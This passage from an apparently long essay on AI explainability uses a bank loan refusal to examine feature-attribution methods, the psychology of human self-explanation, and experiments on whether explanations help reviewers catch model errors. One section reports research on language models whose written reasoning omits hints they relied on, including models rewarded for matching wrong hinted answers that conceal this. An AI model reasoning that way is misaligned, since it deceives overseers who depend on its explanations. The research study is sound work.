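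A feature's contribution to a score doesn't show whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the score. Suppose two banks score applicants on income alone. At both, an applicant scores 0.20 and the average is 0.60, so income contributes -0.40. Earning £1,000 more would raise her score at one bank but lower it at the other, where scores dip just above her income. The contribution is the same at both because it compares her with applicants who may be nothing like her.

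Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for any number of features, as long as the model can be flexible enough, which neural networks generally are. Suppose someone uses only the contribution to judge whether the score rises or falls near the applicant. Sensitivity is how reliably they recognise one of these patterns and specificity how reliably they recognise the other, each in the worst case. Then

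$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, which is already the limit.

A worst case may be rare, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and varied one feature at a time to see how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing when used to identify the better direction in which to change a feature or the features to which the model was sensitive. LIME and other local methods could do better on simple tables, but not on images.

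As an alternative, they suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and running the model many times to find out. If the applicant asks whether earning £1,000 more would help, the bank can change the income and rerun the model. Part of premise 1 therefore still holds, because the bank can faithfully answer a definite question about its model even when it can't give a faithful general account of the refusal.

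Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much even a correct explanation reveals. They start with all the models the bank might be using that give this applicant 0.20. An explanation rules out some of these models, and the researchers call it informative if the remaining models are also less complex as a group, which they measure by how well models in that group could fit random labels.

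By this standard, counterfactuals are uninformative if the model may be any smooth function, and SHAP is uninformative if it may be any decision tree. If £45,000 would have got the applicant the loan, £46,000 might not have, because an unrestricted model's score could fall below the pass mark again. The explanation becomes informative if the bank also guarantees that the score cannot change faster than a stated rate, or that the explanation holds for everyone within a stated range. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model with useful explanations for every case must already be simple, which would support Rudin's preference for interpretable models.

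This standard is strict, though. The statement about £45,000 is true whatever the rest of the model looks like, and it can still reveal that her income was recorded wrongly. But she can't rely on it to plan unless the bank guarantees it.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This text looks like the explanation that LIME and SHAP only approximate. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can use it to rationalise answers that came from superficial cues in the prompt. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes and found that models could still reach the correct answer, which means that in those cases the answer did not depend on the full text.

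Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built on Turpin's method in April 2025. Its researchers gave two reasoning models, which are models trained to write long working before they answer, multiple-choice questions with a hint added to the prompt. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and another put the answer in what looked like the question's metadata. The researchers checked that the models had used the hints and then counted how often the written reasoning mentioned them:

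| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All hints | 25% | 39% |
| Hints of a more worrying kind, such as one said to come from unauthorised access | 41% | 19% |

Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Training Claude to rely more on its reasoning for hard maths and coding problems at first made it mention the hint more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings their reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. The reasoning often argued at length for the wrong answer instead.

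A loan file can contain hints too. If a colleague has written "I have a bad feeling about this one" in the margin, the language model might recommend refusal because of that remark but cite the arrears. The employee cannot tell from the explanation that the remark made the difference.

We shouldn't treat these percentages as fixed properties of the models. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), earlier experiments suggest that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning together. Researchers who later repeated Anthropic's hint test judged R1's reasoning far more faithful than Anthropic had. Some of the difference may come from the grading, because the judges, usually other language models, can disagree about whether a text acknowledges the hint. Anthropic also points out that its questions were easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning. On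 harder tasks, a model may have to write down what it is using.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a different objection, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. If both the remark and the arrears pushed the model towards refusal, an explanation that cites only the arrears is incomplete but not invented. The objection is fair, because an omission doesn't always make an explanation false, but it doesn't help an employee who needs to know whether the applicant would have been accepted without the remark.

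Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions on ordinary test questions, such as a model giving the same answer to two opposite questions and arguing for it differently each time. Reasoning models did better than others but were not entirely faithful. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than models not trained to reason. This improvement may not continue in newer models. When researchers repeated the hint test, OpenAI's GPT-5 was fairly faithful, but its later GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the hints they followed. For these models, though, the researchers could read only a summary of the reasoning.

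A more direct check is to look inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimates the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1.

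The answer is correct, and the explanation describes a correct way to add, but not what the model did. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from text written by people and learned to add separately, during training, without any such text to guide it. If so, the same could happen with loans, because a model that has read thousands of refusal letters can write a good one whatever led it to recommend refusal.

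Tracing can also confirm an explanation. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found in its computation the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. For the cosine of a large number, its explanation sometimes described a calculation that they found no trace of. But the method captured only a fraction of what the model computed. A person also needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words, so no bank could use the method in that form on each loan file.

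### Whether a simplification is good enough

The philosopher Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that critics ask too much of post hoc explanations. Scientists understand the world through models that are false in detail. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, but an engineer can use it to estimate how much heating a sealed tank will raise the pressure inside. In the same way, LIME's straight line can show what mattered for cases close to one applicant's because it leaves out the rest of the bank's model.

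This is a good reply to the complaint that any explanation simpler than the model must be worthless. But the engineer also knows where the gas law breaks down, such as at very high pressure, because others have measured it. Someone given LIME's coefficients doesn't know their limits unless the bank tests how well they fit the model and passes on the result. A simplification must also resemble what it simplifies. The schoolbook account of 36 + 59 describes a different procedure from the two paths Anthropic traced, so it cannot be defended as an idealisation.

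How much error is acceptable in an explanation depends on what the reader wants to do with it. A rough answer is enough for an employee checking whether arrears played any part in the refusal. An applicant working out how much more she must earn before reapplying needs a more precise one, because the error may be larger than the increase she needs.

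## Whether human reasoning is any less opaque

Kovite, a lawyer who advises the American Red Cross on the laws of war, rejects the assumption that people can explain their own decisions. Campaigners against autonomous weapons object that nobody can ask an algorithm why it killed someone. She replies that commanders have always learned less from asking soldiers than they thought, because people decide first and find reasons afterwards, cannot observe themselves doing either, and tend to find reasons that flatter them. She argues that an algorithm built to explain its decisions could give commanders a more accurate answer, and that they could correct its mistakes more easily than a soldier's.

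Kovite applies this even to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983, when a launch-detection system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack. Petrov chose not to escalate the warning and later gave several reasons: the Americans would hardly start a war with five missiles, the system was new, the report had passed its checks suspiciously fast, and ground radar had not confirmed it. He also mentioned "a funny feeling in my gut", and Kovite thinks this feeling probably influenced his decision more than any of the reasons.

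Petrov's account doesn't settle that, since the feeling may have been his reaction to seeing only five missiles. The question also matters less than she implies, because whatever moved him, other people can check whether five missiles and no radar confirmation were good grounds for doubting the report. Philosophers call such grounds normative reasons, and they call what actually moved him his motivating reason. His superiors would need to know his motivating reason to predict how he would handle the next alarm.

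### Detergents and stockings

The first experiment Kovite describes comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). The researchers had 81 psychology students memorise a list of word pairs, eight of which they had chosen to influence later answers. For example, they expected students who had learned "ocean-moon" to be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the cues doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. When the researchers asked immediately afterwards why they had given each answer, the students said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

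According to Kovite, none of the explanations mentioned the word pairs. The paper says that students "almost never" mentioned them, and that about a third agreed that the words had probably had an effect when the researchers asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that even these students were aware of the influence. For each expected answer, they compared the number of students who reported an influence with an estimate of how many it had affected:

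$$\text{awareness ratio}=\frac{\text{students who reported an influence}}{\text{cued students who gave the answer}-\text{uncued students who gave it}}$$

Depending on the answer, the number of students who reported an influence ranged from 0 to 244% of the number who had probably been influenced. The students seem to have been guessing about what affected their answers.

The doubling also means that about half of the students who gave an expected answer after seeing its cue would have given it anyway. For those students, "My mother uses Tide" may have been the true explanation, but nobody can tell which students they were. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their subjects may often have been right that something else mattered more.

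Anthropic's hint test had much the same design, and Claude often left the hint out of its explanation, just as the students left out the word pairs. The rates are not comparable, though, because the hint pointed to one answer, while the word pairs only made an answer more likely.

In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewer asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had played a part.

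Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions by applying a general theory about what usually causes what, rather than by looking inward. They gave 152 students an extract from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby, but left a description of the messy crib out of some students' copies. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted nearly the same effect. They had no experience of the passage to look back on, so they must have relied on a theory, and the similar answers suggest that the other students did too.

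People should then be right about their reasons when the real influence is noticeable and a plausible cause. If the loan officer confirms a refusal because of the arrears, he will probably say so. But if he confirms it because the tone of the applicant's letter made him dislike her, he may still say it was the arrears, and believe it. Nisbett and Wilson found something similar when students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold. Those who saw the cold version disliked his appearance, mannerisms and accent, and said these had made them like him less. But his appearance and accent were essentially the same in both versions, so the students seem to have reversed cause and effect.

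The researchers chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we cannot infer from the results how often people misreport their reasons in general. But the researchers were no better than their subjects at predicting which influences would have an effect.

### Swapped photographs and a divided brain

The second experiment Kovite cites shows that people will explain a choice they did not make. In this study, published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps immediately, and at most 26% when counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Kovite's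 figure of 25% is close to the higher count.

Participants who missed the swap gave reasons such as liking the woman's earrings. This effect is called choice blindness. A follow-up paper, *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), compared the wording of the reasons given for real and swapped choices and found very few differences. A reader could not have identified the invented reasons from their wording, and the loan officer has the same difficulty with a language model's written explanation. Johansson and colleagues also remark that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, although no research programme was then continuing its experiments.

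The experiment with swapped photographs does not show that participants were wrong about the reasons for their real choices. Someone who had picked a face for its smile might have correctly given that reason if the experimenter had handed over the right photograph. The participants also had little at stake, whereas a loan officer defending an approval would probably notice if he had meant to refuse.

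Kovite discusses a patient whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of his brain. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleague Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left half, which controls speech, and a snow scene to the right half. When the patient then chose matching pictures from a set, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel. They asked him why, and he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

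Kovite says that the right half of the patient's brain saw the shovel itself, which leaves out the most important part of the experiment. The right half chose the shovel because it had seen snow. The half that did the talking had not seen the snow, but it still gave a sensible reason for the choice, and the patient did not seem to notice that he was making it up. The experiment shows that a person can invent a reason in this way, but it provides little evidence about how often people with intact brains do so.

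### When people's reports are reliable

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon objected in the 1980s that the accuracy of people's reports depends on what they are asked and when. In their view, people can accurately report what they are attending to if they say it aloud as they work. If they are asked afterwards why they did something, they may have to infer the answer, especially if they never paid attention to the cause. Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked afterwards, and they acknowledge that their studies do not rule out accurate reports from people who are trained or interrupted mid-thought. If Ericsson and Simon are right, the notes a loan officer makes while reading a file are better evidence of his thinking than a reason he gives at the end.

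In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an expert interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected the swap 80% of the time, whereas people usually miss it without help. The researchers accept that people are ordinarily unaware of how they decide, but conclude that they can become aware with help. But remembering the chosen face better would also help someone spot a swap, so the result does not prove that participants knew what had caused their choice. It would also be impractical for a bank to provide an expert interview for every file.

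Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in a 2014 review that many supposed demonstrations of unconscious influence rely on poor tests of awareness. The stocking study is an example. Shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right, and if each pair seemed as good as the one before, they may have settled on the last. Nisbett and Wilson suggest a similar habit of "shopping around". If so, the shoppers compared each pair with the previous one, and position affected the choice only by setting the order of comparison. They could then truthfully deny caring about position, and nobody had asked them about the comparison.

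Kovite's claim that people decide first and justify afterwards is too general. The experiments give good evidence that people overlook minor influences and name more plausible ones instead. They do not show that a person who cites an obvious and important fact, such as a missed payment, is usually wrong about what influenced the decision. Kovite notes that people can identify influences that are noticeable and plausible, but she does not consider how many ordinary decisions this may cover.

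### Two attacks in Afghanistan

Even if people explain themselves badly, Kovite still has to show that explainable AI would do better. She gives two cases from Afghanistan.

In 2011, American soldiers mistook girls cutting grass for men digging and moving rocks to build a fighting position, at least one with a weapon slung across his back. The girls had metal sickles and were using their headscarves to carry the grass. The commander called in air support and authorised an attack in self-defence. Kovite, who takes the case from a 2018 report by the research organisation CNA, points out that enemy fighters had attacked the soldiers in that area every day of the previous week. She thinks these vivid recent attacks made the danger seem greater than it was, and that the soldiers then saw what they expected to see. She argues that an algorithm would have used longer-term data, and that a well-designed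 one could have picked up signs the soldiers missed.

Using longer-term data would have helped only if the previous week was unrepresentative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that what the soldiers saw is five times as likely if the people are fighters as if they are farmers. The probability that they are fighters then depends on how common fighters are among such groups:

| Data used | Share of such groups who are fighters | Probability after the sighting |
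|---|---|---|
| The past year | 5% | 21% |
| The past week | 40% | 77% |

If fighters have just moved into the area, the figure for the past year is the misleading one. Somebody still has to choose the period when an algorithm is used, but the algorithm can make that choice visible, which is the best part of Kovite's argument. A commander who learns that the warning depends on last week's attacks can ask for it to be recalculated with a year's data, but he cannot remove the influence of those attacks from a soldier's judgment.

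In the second case, an American gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz in 2015 and killed about 40 people. The intended target was a building of similar shape that Taliban fighters had occupied. Before the attack, a crew member questioned whether they had the right target and asked whether the people outside might be civilians. The man on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the nine people there were hostile. His answer assumed that the crew were looking at the right compound, which was what the crew member had questioned. Kovite thinks a machine is unlikely to reason in a circle like this or to skip a full reassessment when somebody asks for one.

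However, a reassessment helps only if it uses different information. A machine given the same wrong building and the same description of its occupants would probably have given the same answer twice. General John Campbell, then commander of US forces in Afghanistan, described another missed chance when he summarised the military's inquiry for reporters in November 2015. Just before firing, the crew sent the building's coordinates to their headquarters. Headquarters had access to a list of places not to attack, which included the hospital, but nobody realised that the coordinates matched. A simple program could have compared them and raised an alarm, with no machine learning and no explanation beyond the match itself. But machines also contributed to the mistake. According to Campbell, the aircraft's targeting system had first directed the crew to an open field, which led them to search for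 a building that fitted the description.

Neither case shows that the people involved misreported their reasons. The soldiers in the first case mistook girls for men and sickles for weapons, and could have said accurately what they thought they saw. At Kunduz, the bad reason was in the radio exchange, where anyone could question it. People decided badly in both cases, but Kovite needs cases in which a false account of a decision kept others from correcting it.

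Kovite's argument also relies too heavily on the assumption that the algorithm is "well-designed". She compares soldiers under fire with an algorithm that nobody had built, and assumes it would detect the clues they missed. Her claim about transparency likewise depends on DARPA's research succeeding. Explanations of existing systems can also be false, as when a language model's description of how it added two numbers doesn't match the method it used. Kovite quotes a warning that simplified explanations can hide a system's faults and applies it to people, but it applies equally to the software.

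### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use similar evidence to argue that critics ask more of machines than of people. They support a legal right to explanation, but object to laws that would require AI systems to reveal their inner workings. Their argument needs four premises:

- Human deciders cannot reveal the process that produced their decisions.
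- We accept their practical reasons instead, meaning the beliefs and aims that support a decision.
- AI systems can provide reasons of a similar kind.
- The standard should depend on how much is at stake, and not on whether a person or a machine decides.

If all four are true, asking an AI system for more than practical reasons is a double standard.

The claim that human decision-makers are opaque draws on evidence about judges as well as on psychology. A judge may settle on a fair outcome and then search for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility, and they review many discretionary decisions only within narrow limits. Zerilli and colleagues also cite a review which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly. This is decent evidence that written reasons can leave out what influenced a judge's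 decision, but it does not show that judges are as opaque as neural networks, because nobody has compared the two on the same scale.

Zerilli and colleagues support the claim that we accept practical reasons with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour. We can explain what a thing does by its physics, by its design, or by its beliefs and desires, as if it were a rational agent. Suppose Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. Those reasons explain why she stayed in, and a complete account of her neurons would not help. The researchers argue that a court's reasons work the same way, even though the court has to consider more.

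Brożek and colleagues argue that we seldom notice how opaque other minds are because we automatically interpret one another through beliefs and desires, and a decision seems transparent once we can name some. They think an algorithm seems strange because it makes decisions that we expect only from beings with minds, and they doubt that familiarity will change this. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues likewise think that people overestimate how well they understand human decisions, as Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society.

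Zerilli and colleagues then claim that AI systems can already provide similar reasons. A car insurer could tell a customer how much her age and night driving affected her price, describe a similar driver, or say how much less she would have to drive at night to get the lowest price. But if these reasons come from methods such as LIME, they have the faults of those methods. A judge's stated reasons may be unfaithful as well, which would make the judge and the software equal in this respect but would also be a reason to trust both less.

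The premise about stakes is the most attractive of the four. If a decision can ruin someone, she deserves a good explanation, whether a human or an algorithm makes it. Critics sometimes object that one algorithm can affect millions of people. Zerilli and colleagues reply that supreme courts and heads of government can too, and should meet the same high standard. This reply is less convincing for a bank. An applicant refused by one loan officer may find another who disagrees, but if every branch uses the same model, she will get the same answer everywhere. By Zerilli and colleagues' own test, the bank should therefore explain the model more fully than one officer's opinion.

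They also accept that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less biased than people, because there would be little point in using machines that were no better than the people they replaced. In 2018 they thought that nobody had argued that machines could also be more transparent than people, but Kovite argued this the following year.

### Three reasons to ask more of machines

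The philosophers Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that practical reasons are sometimes not enough. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people. The explanation that the plane's stability system "believed" the nose was too high and therefore pushed it down is accurate but incomplete. An engineer who wants to prevent another crash also needs to know that the design depended heavily on one sensor, which had failed.

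We sometimes explain people by their design too, for example when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily. But we know much less about the design of a brain and cannot easily change one, whereas we can usually inspect and change an algorithm. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we therefore have more responsibility for what algorithms do, and a default reason to hold them to a higher standard than people.

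This shows that investigators and auditors should have access to the design, but not that a refused applicant needs it. Zerilli and colleagues are mostly concerned with people like the applicant. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because each is right about a different group.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some systems have no practical reasons to give. Suppose that a network recognises dogs in photographs by combining pixel values into a quantity such as

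$$x_1^7\cdot\frac{1}{x_2^3}\cdot x_4\cdot\sqrt[3]{x_5}$$

No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this. We could invent one that sounds close, but we could not check whether it was faithful. The problem is serious for images, but less so for a model whose inputs are income and arrears, because applicants already understand those terms.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that AI may be as transparent as people but still rejects the double standard argument. He is concerned with what the hidden processes might do. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar conditions, so their hidden workings are fairly stable and similar from one person to the next, whereas AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data. Hill's extreme example is a machine that carries out its instructions in a strange way that no human would, by turning the universe into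 paper clips. He also fears that AI will discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect than familiar prejudice.

Hill's argument holds without the paper clip example. A bank knows from long experience that loan officers get tired and favour people like themselves, so it can look for those faults, but it has no such experience with a model it installed last month. Hill accepts that this difference could disappear if one kind of AI changed slowly and people had observed it for a long time. A bank may already find a three-rule model it has used for ten years more predictable than its staff.

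Another reply, from some philosophers, is that when we state our reasons we also commit ourselves to acting on them, an idea they call mindshaping. Suppose the loan officer tells the applicant that he refused her because of the arrears. If he approves someone with similar arrears next week, his colleagues can accuse him of inconsistency. He therefore has a motive to treat arrears as he said he did, and his explanation may become true of later decisions even if it was false of hers. An explanation from LIME has no such effect on the model. If it names age when the model used ethnicity, the model will keep using ethnicity until a developer changes it.

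Later choice-blindness experiments suggest that defending a choice they never made can change people's preferences. When researchers showed participants the same faces again, they tended to choose the one they had first rejected and then defended. In another study, researchers secretly switched people's ratings of a political statement to the opposite view. Many still held the switched view a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

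These experiments also show the problem with relying on mindshaping. The participants became consistent with a reason that had not originally motivated them. If the bank officer did the same, the next applicant might be able to predict her chances better, but the first would still not know why the officer refused her. Consistency also depends on someone being able to check it. Friends notice when we contradict ourselves, but an applicant sees only her own refusal, so colleagues or auditors have to hold the officer to the stated reason.

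The commitment does not have to come from the decider, either. A bank could promise never to refuse anyone for arrears unless the arrears exceed a published limit, and build that limit into its software. Language models complicate the contrast further, because the reasons a model writes before its recommendation become part of the text from which it generates that recommendation, and so can influence it. But those reasons do not carry over to the next applicant unless the bank supplies them again.

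### Whether having to give reasons improves decisions

Stated reasons might also be worth demanding because people decide more carefully when they have to give them. Zerilli and colleagues are sceptical, and mention an experiment that Ellen Langer and colleagues published in 1978, in which someone asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the person wanted to copy five pages, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 93% agreed when given the empty reason that the person needed to make copies. For twenty pages, the empty reason made no difference, but a real reason raised agreement from 24% to 42%. People seem to pay more attention to the quality of a reason when more is at stake for them.

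In the standard review of research on people who have to give reasons, published in 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more self-critically only under rather narrow conditions. People must know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it, and they must not know what their audience thinks. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy and about how people reached their decision, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

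Tetlock showed in 1983 that it matters when people learn they will have to justify a judgement. Participants read the evidence in a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who were told before reading the evidence that they would have to justify it did not make this mistake, but telling people afterwards did not help. A bank that asks its loan officer for a reason after he has pressed "confirm" will probably get a defence of the decision he has already made. If he also knows that his manager dislikes overturned refusals, he can easily satisfy the manager by letting refusals stand.

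Having to justify a judgement can even make it worse. In a 1989 experiment, Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict students' grades from a mixture of useful and irrelevant facts. Those who had to justify their predictions gave more weight to the irrelevant facts. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams had a correlation of 0.55 with those of trained tasters, compared with 0.11 for students who first wrote down reasons for their preferences. Wilson and Schooler argued that people mention what is easy to put into words and then adjust their preferences to match. This should be less of a danger with loan decisions, because the important facts in a loan file are already in words and numbers.

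A later study by Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues, published in 2017, complicates Lerner and Tetlock's advice to ask people how they reached a decision. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, forecasters were randomly assigned to be held accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. All three accountable groups did better than the group that was not accountable. Forecasters accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those accountable for reasoning were better at passing on useful knowledge to others.

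A bank cannot easily copy the more accurate arrangement. It learns when an approved applicant fails to repay, but not when a refused applicant would have repaid, unless it lends to some of those applicants as a test. A loan officer who answers only for results therefore gets blamed for bad loans but never for mistaken refusals, so his safest course is to confirm the model's refusals.

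## Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

A loan officer who is willing to overturn a mistaken refusal still has to recognise the mistake. Premise 2 is that an explanation helps him do so. Researchers test this by giving people cases with known answers. They show one group only a model's output and another group the output with an explanation, then count how many cases each group gets right.

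### Agreement and accuracy

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) measures overreliance as the share of a model's wrong outputs that people accept. Complementary performance means the person and the model together get more cases right than either does alone.

Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a reviewer accepts 95% of its right outputs and 70% of its wrong ones. A persuasive explanation raises these acceptance rates to 98% and 85%. Since there are only two answers, rejecting a wrong output gives the right one.

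| Out of 100 cases | Output alone | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 76 | 78.4 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 14 | 17 |
| Total agreement with the model | 90 | 95.4 |
| Errors caught | 6 | 3 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 81.4 |

The reviewer agrees with the model more often, but he catches half as many errors and makes slightly fewer correct decisions. If the model is right with probability $p$, and he accepts a share $a$ of its right outputs and $b$ of its wrong ones, then

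$$\text{share of correct decisions}=p\,a+(1-p)(1-b)$$

The same explanation appears to help when the model is better. If the model is right in 90 of 100 cases, the same changes in acceptance raise the reviewer's correct decisions from 88.5 to 89.7. He is still worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but accepting more outputs makes him right more often because fewer of them are wrong. An experimenter who compared only those two figures would report a benefit, although the bank would have got 90 right without the reviewer.

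A test for complementary performance, which requires the team to do better than either the reviewer or the model alone, can miss a loss in a similar way. Suppose the reviewer would get 74 cases right alone and the model gets 80. The team passes the test if it gets 82 right without the explanation, and it still passes if it gets 81.4 right with it, even though the explanation made its decisions worse.

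### Reviews of beer and books

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier experiments had mostly used models much more accurate than the people using them. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with help, but the model alone reached 87%. Explanations could improve scores in such experiments simply by making people accept the model's answers more often.

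Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and gave each one of three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for Amazon book reviews, or answering logic questions from the US law school entrance test. One group worked alone, another saw the model's answer and its confidence, and the remaining groups also saw an explanation, such as highlighting of the words in the review that LIME had identified as most influential. Each group had about 100 people per task. On the review tasks, workers earned an extra bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy. The model was right 84% of the time, so they could not earn the bonus by copying its answers.

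On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, which was better than either people or the model did alone. When the model also highlighted words to explain its answer, they scored 88%, which was not a statistically significant change. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

The totals combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the invented example. When one of the researchers picked out the most convincing phrases by hand, people liked the help more but were no more accurate than with phrases chosen by LIME. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the hand-picked phrases rated the model's assistance useful, compared with 57%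 of those who saw only its confidence.

The book reviews were an exception, since highlighting improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could already judge those reviews correctly, so they noticed the model's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. That would explain why the highlights did no harm there, but not why people did better with them than with the confidence figure.

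The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Suspecting that an answer is wrong helps only if the reviewer can then work out the right one independently.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Rudin's interpretable models might avoid the problem, because a reviewer who can follow the whole calculation should notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, running four experiments in which 3,800 lay participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model.

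The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features, depending on the group. Some participants saw its weights and others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which nearly all the predictions were the same in every group, so differences in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than other people followed a black box with eight features, even though following it would have improved their estimates.

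The last two apartments tested whether people could spot a mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, and the researchers included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who saw the model's weights could see why the price was inflated, but they corrected it less than those who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to match the rest of the country, had the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups' estimates differed from the model's price by similar amounts.

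The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the researchers gave some participants a short note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

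Rudin's models may still be better for audits and for refused applicants. But a reviewer working through files may benefit more from a plain warning that the model has rarely processed an application like this one than from seeing the model's weights.

### A hundred experiments together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' $g$, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores:

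| Comparison | Average $g$ |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | -0.23 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | -0.54 |
| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 |

AI usually improved people's performance, but on average people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI. In one of the experiments they include, people classified images of birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In the same experiment's hotel review task, people reached 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

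Vaccaro and colleagues found that giving people an explanation made no significant difference to the results, and they suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations. This suggestion goes a little further than the evidence supports. The results varied greatly between experiments, and the analysis treated explanations as one category, so if some kinds help and others do harm, their effects could cancel out. The researchers suspect that an explanation's effect depends on other features of the task, but they had too few experiments to test this.

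The relevant comparison also depends on why a bank uses reviewers. If the law or the bank's own rules require a person to make the decision, the bank cannot use the AI alone, so the relevant figure is the improvement over the person alone. If the bank keeps reviewers because it expects them to catch the model's mistakes, it is more relevant to compare the person and AI together with whichever performs better alone, and those results are discouraging.

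### When checking is cheaper than solving

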